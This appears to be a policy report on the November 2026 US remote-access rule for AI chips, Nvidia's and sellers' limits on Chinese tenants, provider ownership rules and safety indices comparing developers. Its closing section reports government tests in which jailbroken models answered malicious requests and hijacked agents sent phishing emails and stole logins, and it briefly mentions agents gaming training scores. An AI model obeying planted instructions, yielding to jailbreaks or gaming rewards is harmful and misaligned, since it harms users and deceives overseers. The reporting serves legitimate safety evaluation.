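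Outside the United States, the rental limit depends on the tenant's affiliation and is the same for all operators. The licence to receive chips depends on the operator's affiliation and location.

### The licence requirement for five countries

A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between companies there, whatever the chips are for. No licence is needed if the recipient is based in the United States or has its ultimate parent there, but the seller must then file monthly reports with BIS. These list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

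The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It mentioned several possible responses, including restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements, a move to a less favourable country group, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved.

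BIS has a practical reason to trust American-owned companies more, because it can question and punish the parent directly. The exemption also suits the commercial policy that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described to Congress in 2025, when he said allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator", according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

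An American parent does not guarantee good security, as Cadence's guilty plea shows. The monthly reporting requirement is also undemanding, and sellers could meet it just as well for a Malaysian-owned company. BIS could have offered a similar exemption to any operator that reported its chips and customers and accepted inspections, which would have let well-run local companies earn the same treatment.

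### The evidence for choosing those five

BIS justified its choice by saying that the countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Lutnick made that determination, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS did not publish evidence for each country, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to piece together the case from other sources.

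The case is strongest for Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 the Commerce Department drafted a narrower rule for Malaysia and Thailand, which officials saw as possible smuggling routes. The Bangkok Post reported a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia, based on trade data. It also reported that Singaporean prosecutors had charged three men with fraud over the true destination of AI servers, in a case that also involved sales to Malaysia. The entities added to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 were also in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, with none in Indonesia or Brazil.

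High imports show only that a country has many chips. American companies such as Oracle were investing heavily in Malaysia, and other data centres there grew by renting to Chinese customers, which they had reason to think was legal. The prosecutions in Singapore suggest that smugglers used the country, but also that its authorities act against them, as BIS says it wants them to.

Brazil is the hardest choice to explain. It was not in the 2025 draft and is far from the South-east Asian trade. ByteDance's TikTok announced a large data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará in December 2025, so officials may have worried about Brazilian companies hosting chips for Chinese ones. President Trump quarrelled with Brazil's government in 2025 over the trial of its former president, but no public evidence connects that dispute to chips.

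The Information had earlier reported that the list would also include Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal, but neither appears in the final rule. Norway had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. If the report was right, officials were still debating which countries were risky shortly before they published the list, and they have not said why they dropped these two. New intelligence or lobbying by a friendly government could explain the change.

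### Where conduct counts

The best opportunity for Chinese companies is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The rental limit does not apply if the tenant uses the chips only for such a system and BIS receives a report. WilmerHale quotes BIS's definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that also writes text or makes images does not qualify.

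A company from any country can meet this criterion, because it concerns what the company does with its chips. It is also a change in BIS's thinking, since a main argument for the headquarters test was that outsiders cannot tell what a buyer computes. For rented chips, BIS now accepts a report and the word "exclusively" as enough. This is more reasonable for rented chips than for sold ones, because the operator can watch for unusual workloads and end the contract. But the exemption does not limit the total computing power of Chinese companies.

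A Chinese company that wants to train models has a less certain opening. BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, with no presumption of denial. BIS is therefore more open to a Malaysian operator renting H100s to ByteDance than to a sale of the same chips to ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary, since the sale would still face a presumption of denial. This makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a tenant, but chips are hard to take back once they are sold. Much depends on how BIS uses its discretion, and it has not published what an operator could do to win approval. BIS can also require an individual company to get a licence for a particular customer or destination, so the practical limits may be stricter than the published ones.

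For the five countries, the published criteria that concern conduct apply to governments, so an operator in Johor can influence them only through lobbying.

BIS considers who owns a developer and how many chips it uses, but its criteria do not include the developer's safety record. According to CyberScoop, the controls reflect growing concern about AI's dangers in hacking and bioweapon design. A Chinese developer could reduce those dangers by testing its models and withholding the ones that fail. An official could take such tests into account in a case-by-case review, but BIS has given developers no reason to expect it.

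### The dispute over legal authority

For years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

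BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House has passed versions of the bill, but none has become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute to control remote access, and doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the new rule.

BIS replies that the control is "a logical extension of existing controls". Congress let BIS restrict exports based on their end use, and the EAR already treated a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so on this view BIS is still regulating chips rather than services.

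The reply is convincing for new chips, because shipping them abroad is plainly an export. It is less convincing when a data centre rents out chips it already has, since a licence for a new tenant looks much like a licence to provide a service. The 90-day deadline is the hardest part to defend. Operators that were already over the limit have not changed how their chips are used, so it is difficult to identify any transfer.

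BIS weakened its position by claiming that the 2023 rule had always barred a Chinese company from renting most of a data centre. If BIS already had that power, its support for a bill to obtain a similar one is odd. National Law Review treats the claim as a retroactive ban, and notes that in 2025 BIS had also declined to enforce the provisions of the Diffusion Rule that would have limited renting to China. BIS might answer that it never said Chinese companies could use a foreign operator as a front. That answer is fair for a data centre built on a Chinese company's orders, but less so for an independent one whose largest customer was Chinese.

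A court may never settle this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for making regulations, including inviting comments first, and from most of the usual procedures for challenging them in court. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had gone beyond the Act altogether, and data-centre operators that depend on BIS for licences are reluctant to sue it.

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The wording would let Commerce officials distance themselves from a measure that Nvidia opposed, or let other officials take credit for it.

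While Commerce was holding back Entity List additions during the truce with China, the Treasury wrote a rule that hurts leading Chinese developers. Trade talks therefore do not block every new restriction on China. A control that formally applies to sellers and data centres in other countries may be easier to issue during a truce than a list that names DeepSeek.

### The security case and the objections

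BIS fears that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train or run models that support the military and intelligence services. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber attacks and disinformation. A ban on selling chips to a company achieves little if the company can use the same chips over a network. The reported delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 suggests that rented chips mattered to at least one leading Chinese developer.

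John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, defended the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies that year, and the new control covers both the H200 and the older H100. ByteDance could therefore have a licence to own H200s near Beijing, while a Malaysian data centre would need a separate licence to rent 758 H100s to the company.

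Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The company had sales to protect, but its argument has some merit. When a developer rents chips in Johor, inspectors can reach the chips, the operator can cut off the developer's access, and the developer keeps writing software for American hardware. Washington loses these advantages if the developer switches to Huawei's chips at home.

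The advantages are smaller than they look. Ending a contract does not take back a model that the tenant has already trained and downloaded. Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips to replace the rented ones, so the rule should slow Chinese developers for some time before it helps Huawei much. The objection becomes stronger as Huawei's output grows.

Enforcement is a more immediate difficulty. BIS has to handle applications for five more countries and for data centres anywhere with large Chinese tenants, while the head of the agency describes his enforcement staff as overstretched. Much of the work will fall on sellers, who have to question data centres about their customers. Bureaucracy Times questions how much extra licences can reduce diversion beyond what better enforcement of the existing rules could achieve. Washington has reportedly also hidden trackers in some shipments.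 These can show where particular chips go, which a national licence requirement cannot do by itself, but not who is logging in to use them.

### Why the rule came when it did

The controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, helps explain the rule's timing. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal, and denies diverting any to China. From late October 2026, press reports tied Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned on 12 November. Commerce officials faced criticism for not acting against Megaspeed. The rule came out four days after the resignation, and BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List a week later.

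The affair explains the rule's contents much less well. Commerce had been drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand since at least 2025, and the press described the rental limits before BIS published them. BIS did not mention Megaspeed in the rule. The affair probably helped officials who wanted the rule prevail over those who opposed it, and reduced Nvidia's influence when the company most needed it.

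On the day Huang resigned, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the rule arrived. Contracts signed that month may not help them much, because BIS gave data centres that were already serving them only 90 days to obtain a licence.

Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would help officials notice a data centre that buys thousands of chips but uses too little electricity to run them, which is a common sign of diversion. The disclosures should also count in Malaysia's favour when BIS weighs the country's export controls. But BIS does not appear to have set out what a government must do to get off the list, so Malaysia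 cannot know whether better controls would end the licence requirement or only make licences easier to obtain.

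## How chip sellers and cloud companies choose customers

The November rule determines when a data centre abroad needs a licence to serve Chinese companies. Nvidia, the firms that sell servers containing its chips, and the companies that rent out those chips can also refuse customers the rule allows them to serve, and some did in autumn 2026. BIS must give reasons when it refuses a licence, but a company can refuse a customer without giving reasons or hearing an appeal. Most public information about these refusals comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

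### Nvidia's limit of half

In the summer of 2026 Nvidia began telling cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their services had to go to non-Chinese customers, the Financial Times reported on 3 November (cited in Stan 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia gave the instruction orally and applied it worldwide, but only to new deals (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Two weeks after the Financial Times report, CNBC reported that Nvidia would not, for now, sell to customers who rented more than half of their graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips Nvidia makes for AI) to Chinese companies (cited in Hindustan Times, *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*).

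Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the Financial Times report, according to Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. It has not published the limit, so it is unclear what the one-half limit applies to. CNBC's sources spoke of chips, while TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes a share of revenue. The two shares can differ if Chinese customers pay different prices from other customers.

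BIS also uses a share of half in its interpretation of the 2023 headquarters test, but it did not spell out that interpretation until November 2026. Nvidia may have heard about it from officials, or its lawyers may have reached the same interpretation. If either happened, the limit began as an attempt to comply with the law as Nvidia understood it. Nvidia was also preparing for the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on renting through the cloud that the House passed in January 2026. It warned buyers that the bill could expose them and Nvidia to legal action.

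Nvidia's limit is a share, so large companies can meet it more easily. Oracle has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-east Asia to Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. It has enough customers elsewhere that it can keep Tencent well below half of its business. A Singapore company with 2,000 chips would break the limit by renting 1,001 of them to a Chinese developer. One Singapore-based operator told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. So the limit tends to favour American cloud companies, even though Nvidia applies it to everyone.

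Nvidia also sets conditions that depend on an operator's conduct. Cloud companies in South-east Asia that want to become official Nvidia partners must use its Fleet Intelligence tracking, which should make it harder to move chips elsewhere unnoticed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the company's field operations, finance and compliance teams clear each cloud partner before it receives any products. In 2026 Nvidia cut the number of approved buyers in Asia by more than half.

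*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by late November Nvidia was also asking neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before allocating any chips. Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. This is partly ordinary business, since a supplier with more orders than stock wants its chips in use, but it also gives Nvidia every tenant's name before the operator gets any chips.

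### The sellers' limit of zero

On 26 November CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply any operator that rented any of the computing power to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, notes that this goes further than Nvidia's own limit. CNBC cited two unnamed sources, and the number of sellers and their market share are not public. The sellers sent the warning after BIS announced its rule on 16 November.

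The table compares how many H100s a neocloud may rent to Chinese companies under each limit, assuming it has a single data centre abroad.

| H100s in the data centre | Nvidia's limit | Legal limit without a licence | Sellers' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 757 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 757 | 0 |

BIS's reading of the 2023 test sets the legal limit in the smallest data centre, and the new threshold sets it in the larger ones. Above about 1,500 H100s, the law is now stricter than Nvidia's limit, which therefore matters only to operators that obtain a licence to exceed 757.

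The sellers' limit is stricter than the law in other ways. As CNBC described it, the warning made no exception for a rental that BIS has licensed, or for a Chinese shop that uses the chips only to recommend products, a use BIS exempts if it receives a report. An operator could therefore have BIS's approval and still be unable to buy chips.

A neocloud that plans to grow has little choice but to comply. Suppose it owns 10,000 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, rents 100 of them to a Chinese company and wants to buy 5,000 more. The hourly price of a B300 had fallen to $7.19 by late November, according to Faisal. At that price, the Chinese company pays at most $6.3 million a year, while the new chips could earn up to $315 million a year. The neocloud will drop the Chinese company, even though that company uses far less than the legal threshold and may have done nothing wrong.

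Nvidia has gone further in some countries. The Financial Times reported that it had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Інше ТВ's *Nvidia обмежила поставки чіпів на тлі спроб запобігти доступу Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Brazil, the fifth country under the new licence requirement, is not on the reported list. During the halt, even a Malaysian operator with no Chinese tenants may be unable to get its servers.

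Banks have also become cautious. Lenders paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Without financing, a data centre cannot buy chips even if it could get a licence.

### Why a seller would go further than the law

A seller can lose far more from a doubtful order than it can earn. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 rack sells for about $600,000 outside China, so an order for ten is worth $6 million. At a 10 per cent profit margin, the seller makes $600,000. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, or $12 million here. On these assumptions, the order loses money on average if the chance of a maximum fine is above 5 per cent. The seller could also lose its export privileges or its supply from Nvidia, which would make that threshold much lower.

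A seller loses nothing by refusing a customer if another will pay the same price, so even a very small risk is a reason to refuse. Demand for chips exceeded supply for most of 2026, but the shortage eased for servers already on their way to data centres with Chinese tenants. Since the rule took effect, thousands of B300s have gone on sale, and rental prices for the chip fell by about 7 per cent in a month.

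A limit of zero is also easier to check than a limit of 757. To apply the legal threshold, a seller has to add up what every Chinese tenant uses at every linked site, include work that other firms do for Chinese companies, and find a way to keep monitoring use after the sale. With a limit of zero, the seller only has to check whether there are any Chinese tenants. It still has to find out who really owns each customer, which is hard when a customer uses a shell company.

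The sellers also had no instructions. "There is a new rule, but no guidance," a cloud executive told the Financial Times, and nobody knew how to apply for the licence as the 90-day deadline approached. If BIS explains what an operator must do and starts to grant licences, some sellers may return to the legal threshold, so their caution so far is weak evidence that they want to keep Chinese tenants out permanently.

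Nvidia has political reasons for caution that a small distributor may not share. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, after eleven days away. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expects the company to "double down on compliance" so that nobody can again accuse it of being too close to China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Nvidia's shares fell by up to 2.6 per cent on 27 November as Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre tied to the Megaspeed affair had Blackwell hardware. Reporters traced one rack by its serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which declined to say who had bought it. Such equipment often passes through several owners, so a seller that checks only its own customer may not know where a server ends up.

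Nvidia also has a financial interest in AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds. Its blog describes a programme in which it supports these companies' credit and takes a share of what they earn on the supported chips. It has separately disclosed possible purchase commitments to neoclouds of up to $32 billion, which depend on its approval. The revenue share gives Nvidia more reason to care who rents the chips, because some of a Chinese customer's payments would reach Nvidia.

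These explanations all concern the seller's own risk. A Chinese tenant with a perfect security record is as much trouble to a distributor as one with a poor record, because the distributor would have to prove the difference to BIS and would gain nothing by doing so. Companies trying to avoid penalties can therefore turn a partial restriction on a nationality into a complete one, without any official deciding that they should.

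### Chinese users on American clouds

American cloud companies were slower to turn Chinese users away. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese public tender documents and reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology through cloud services over the previous year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* describes several of the cases. Four of the organisations named Amazon Web Services as their provider, but they went through Chinese intermediaries rather than contracting with it directly.

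Shenzhen University spent about $28,000, through an intermediary called Yunda Technology, on an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips. At Amazon's list price then of around $12 an hour for an H100, that would have bought roughly 2,300 hours on one chip, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek's V3 training run took. Sichuan University wanted text from a finished model, so it arranged to buy 40 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from the OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

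In a much larger tender, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought 500 cloud servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips have a total processing performance of about 20 million, well over the threshold that BIS set in 2026. A company in Hefei supplied the servers, but the documents did not identify the cloud provider, so this case may not have involved an American cloud. BIS put the university on the Entity List in May 2024 for using American technology in quantum research with possible military uses.

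The purchases were legal, and Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws. After Reuters asked about them, Amazon edited or removed some promotional posts on its Chinese-language pages. Most of the purchases involved little computing power, so the finding matters more for what it shows about intermediaries. A cloud company that checked only the name on the account would have found Yunda and not the university.

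### The 2024 customer-identification proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, certify each year that they were doing so, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The rules would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, which might have exposed some intermediaries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to keep out "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S takes the China chip war to the next level*.

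NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said the executive order behind the reporting requirement might be illegal and would discourage international cooperation on AI. Cloud companies would have had to collect identity documents from many harmless foreign customers, and a well-prepared front company could still have passed the checks.

The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On his first day back, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so he could have gone ahead with them, but no final rule appears to have followed.

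The 2024 proposal covered American cloud companies' data centres in the United States, but the November 2026 rule does not. An operator in Johor now has to tell its supplier who owns its tenants, while an American company that rents out H100s in Virginia has no equivalent federal duty. Whether a Chinese developer can rent chips in Virginia depends mainly on the cloud company's own policy.

The 2023 order had also required developers of potentially dangerous AI systems to share their safety test results with the US government. Commerce's cloud proposal did not make access to computing power depend on those results. Cloud companies would have had to report who was training a large model, but not to ask whether the developer had tested it.

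### What the large cloud companies require

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish standard terms for their cloud services. The table sorts some of the main conditions, as they stood in 2025.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Location | No customers in countries under a comprehensive US embargo, such as Iran and North Korea |
| Sanctions and ownership | At Amazon, a customer declares that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a list of restricted parties, including the Entity List |
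| Use | No illegal activity or attacks on other systems. Microsoft and Google also require written permission to mine cryptocurrency |
| Safety practices | Amazon requires customers who use its AI services for consequential decisions, such as medical ones, to assess the risks and use suitable testing and human oversight |

China is not on the list of forbidden locations. Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services there, run by local partners, though US chip rules keep the best Nvidia chips out of those data centres. A company like ByteDance, which has a Chinese parent but is not on the Entity List, does not break Amazon's ownership condition merely by being Chinese.

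Amazon's condition goes beyond export law for companies on the list. Zhipu's listing does little in law to stop it from renting chips, but it could not truthfully make the declaration Amazon requires to open an account. A cloud company's contract is closer to a test of conduct than the sellers' refusal to allow any Chinese tenants, because it relies on a list that officials compiled name by name. But the declaration depends on the customer's honesty, and an intermediary can make it truthfully while reselling access to someone who could not.

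The ban on unapproved cryptocurrency mining shows that cloud companies are willing to restrict what customers compute when it affects their own business. Miners often use stolen accounts or free trials and leave the provider with the bill. Large training runs are also hard to hide from the company that owns the chips, because they use thousands of chips together for weeks. Several academic schemes for overseeing AI developers would rely on this visibility. However, the testing requirement in Amazon's standard terms applies to ready-made AI services and does not clearly cover a developer that rents bare chips to train its own model. The price that developer pays does not depend on whether, or how thoroughly, it tests the model.

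The large companies negotiate separate contracts with their biggest customers, and these may include undisclosed conditions on security or use. No public report suggests that a developer has lost rented computing power because it tested its models poorly. The customers that have lost access, or are about to, are Chinese companies and the operators that serve them.

### Ownership rules at AI model companies

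AI developers that sell access to their models also choose whom to serve. Until September 2025, the main American developers decided mostly by location. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their products in China, but a Chinese company could often sign up through a subsidiary in another country.

In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred organisations controlled through ownership from places where it does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

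To justify its ban on Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic argued mainly that Chinese law gives the state a hold over a firm's subsidiaries abroad, as defenders of the headquarters test also do. It also feared that such customers would distil its models and use them to compete with American and allied companies. This second reason is partly commercial, because the ban protects Anthropic from rivals as well as the United States from a foreign army, and an outsider cannot tell how much each aim counted.

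Anthropic's rule came out a few weeks before BIS's similar Affiliates Rule and covers more companies. The BIS rule covered only subsidiaries of companies on U.S. trade restriction lists, while Anthropic excludes the majority-owned subsidiaries of every Chinese company, including companies that have not been accused of wrongdoing. BIS soon suspended its rule, while Anthropic tightened its own.

In July 2026, reports described how staff at Chinese firms including ByteDance and Ant Financial had bypassed Anthropic's ban and reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud and software that disguises a user's location. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (2026) says that Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

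Anthropic had also begun to check identities that April. From 8 July its privacy policy allowed it to ask users of its consumer plans, but not business subscribers, for official identification and biometric data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the checks to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government had just closed to foreign nationals. That may explain the timing of the new wording, but the checks began two months before the order.

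Anthropic's updated policy, which took effect on 12 November, makes both a user's location and a company's ownership conditions of access to Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Some users posted that they had passed a check with a Chinese passport and later lost their accounts, while others said they kept theirs. A passport shows citizenship, not where someone lives, so these checks could turn a rule about residence into one about nationality. Anthropic may have closed some of those accounts for other reasons, such as a connection from China or resale of access, and it has not published how many it closed.

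In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list mainly affects defence contracts and does not forbid American companies from selling to listed companies, and because Singapore was not a restricted location.

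OpenAI argued that nationality alone should not decide who gets access. It had also suspended users affiliated with Alibaba, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026). Google said its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong.

OpenAI's approach suits models better than it would suit chips. A chip seller cannot see what a buyer computes, but a company that runs its model on its own servers handles every request and can cut a customer off at once. It therefore has much better evidence of customers' conduct and less reason to judge them by ownership instead. But distillation can look like ordinary use when a customer spreads it over many accounts. Two months after OpenAI and Google defended their sales, the US distillation advisory named Alibaba among other companies.

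Anthropic's rule would have excluded Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary from the start, but it does little to stop people who lie about who they are. It also excludes a Chinese-owned hospital software firm in Singapore that wants to summarise medical notes. Even if the firm tested its product as carefully as any American competitor and accepted regular audits, it would still need a new majority owner to become a customer.

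## How developers' safety records compare across countries

Anthropic refuses to serve a Chinese-owned firm no matter how carefully the firm tests its software, and some chip sellers refuse any neocloud with a Chinese tenant. Such refusals would roughly sort developers by safety if Chinese developers were reliably more careless than American ones. Several evaluators now score developers from both countries by the same method. The leading American developers score well ahead, but among lower-ranked developers, country is a much weaker predictor of safety record.

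### Nine developers on one scale

The Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine of them. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent every company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They graded against fixed standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

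The experts also received a summary of the Chinese regulations in each domain, so that they would not mark a company down just for following state rules where an American company would publish its own policy.

| Developer | Parent's country | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 | US licence needed for H100s at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
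| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | No |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | No |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | No |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- | Yes |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | Yes |
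| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five American companies have an average score of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one, so an official who knew only the companies' nationalities would usually guess correctly which scored higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of those 13 pairs. xAI scores below both Zhipu and Alibaba, and the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two national averages.

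xAI and Mistral can nevertheless get chips freely. In the month the index came out, BIS named xAI among the eight American companies that may receive chips in the UAE without a licence. The institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breach of the company's own risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Zhipu and Alibaba are 0.01 apart, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI was just ahead of Zhipu and Meta just behind it. An American company has therefore placed below Zhipu in both editions, though not the same one. xAI's score may have fallen partly because it did not return the survey this time, which it had done for earlier editions. The Chinese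 scores fell too, DeepSeek's by more than half, and the gap between the national averages widened from 0.83 to 1.04.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, as the three Chinese companies do. A developer that does this cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it later, so some of the apparent gap between countries may be a gap between open and closed models. Openness can explain only part of the grade, since a company with open models can still test them for dangerous abilities, publish the results and protect whistleblowers.

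### Frameworks and dangerous-capability tests

Countries differ most in whether their developers publish safety frameworks, which state the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies have published one, but none of the three Chinese companies has, and the institute also told Mistral to publish a full one. Legal requirements explain part of this difference, since the American companies published fuller versions as US and European compliance deadlines approached.

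By 2025 none of the Chinese companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments, including Zhipu, had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. That year Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework that companies could adopt. The lab then tested leading models in seven areas, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. It set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should stop. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red line.

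The index gives the three leading American companies a C+ for testing for dangerous abilities and every Chinese company an F. Zhipu's June 2026 release of GLM-5.2 fits that grade, because the company reported no results of its own on the model's cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

A published policy is weak evidence of conduct. xAI has a framework and scores higher on that domain than Zhipu, which has none, although xAI's thresholds do not bind it to anything. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their danger limits, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute also wrote that the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation, not leadership by the companies. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but people exposed to a model have little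 reason to care whether its developer took precautions by choice or because the law required them.

Chinese developers also seem to have changed their safety practices since the index stopped collecting evidence. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's help with cyber offence. It also described DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from gaming their training scores. None of these individual measures amounts to a framework that would commit the company to do the same for its next model.

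### What US government testers found

Tests of AI models give more direct evidence of developers' conduct than documents do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, tests models for the U.S. Commerce Department.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Using a common jailbreaking technique, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. They also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an agent handles. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users'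 login details.

Zhipu's model did much better ten months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that 31 publicly known hijacking attacks all failed. The model also refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It did badly when the purpose was less obvious, and never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a software flaw step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

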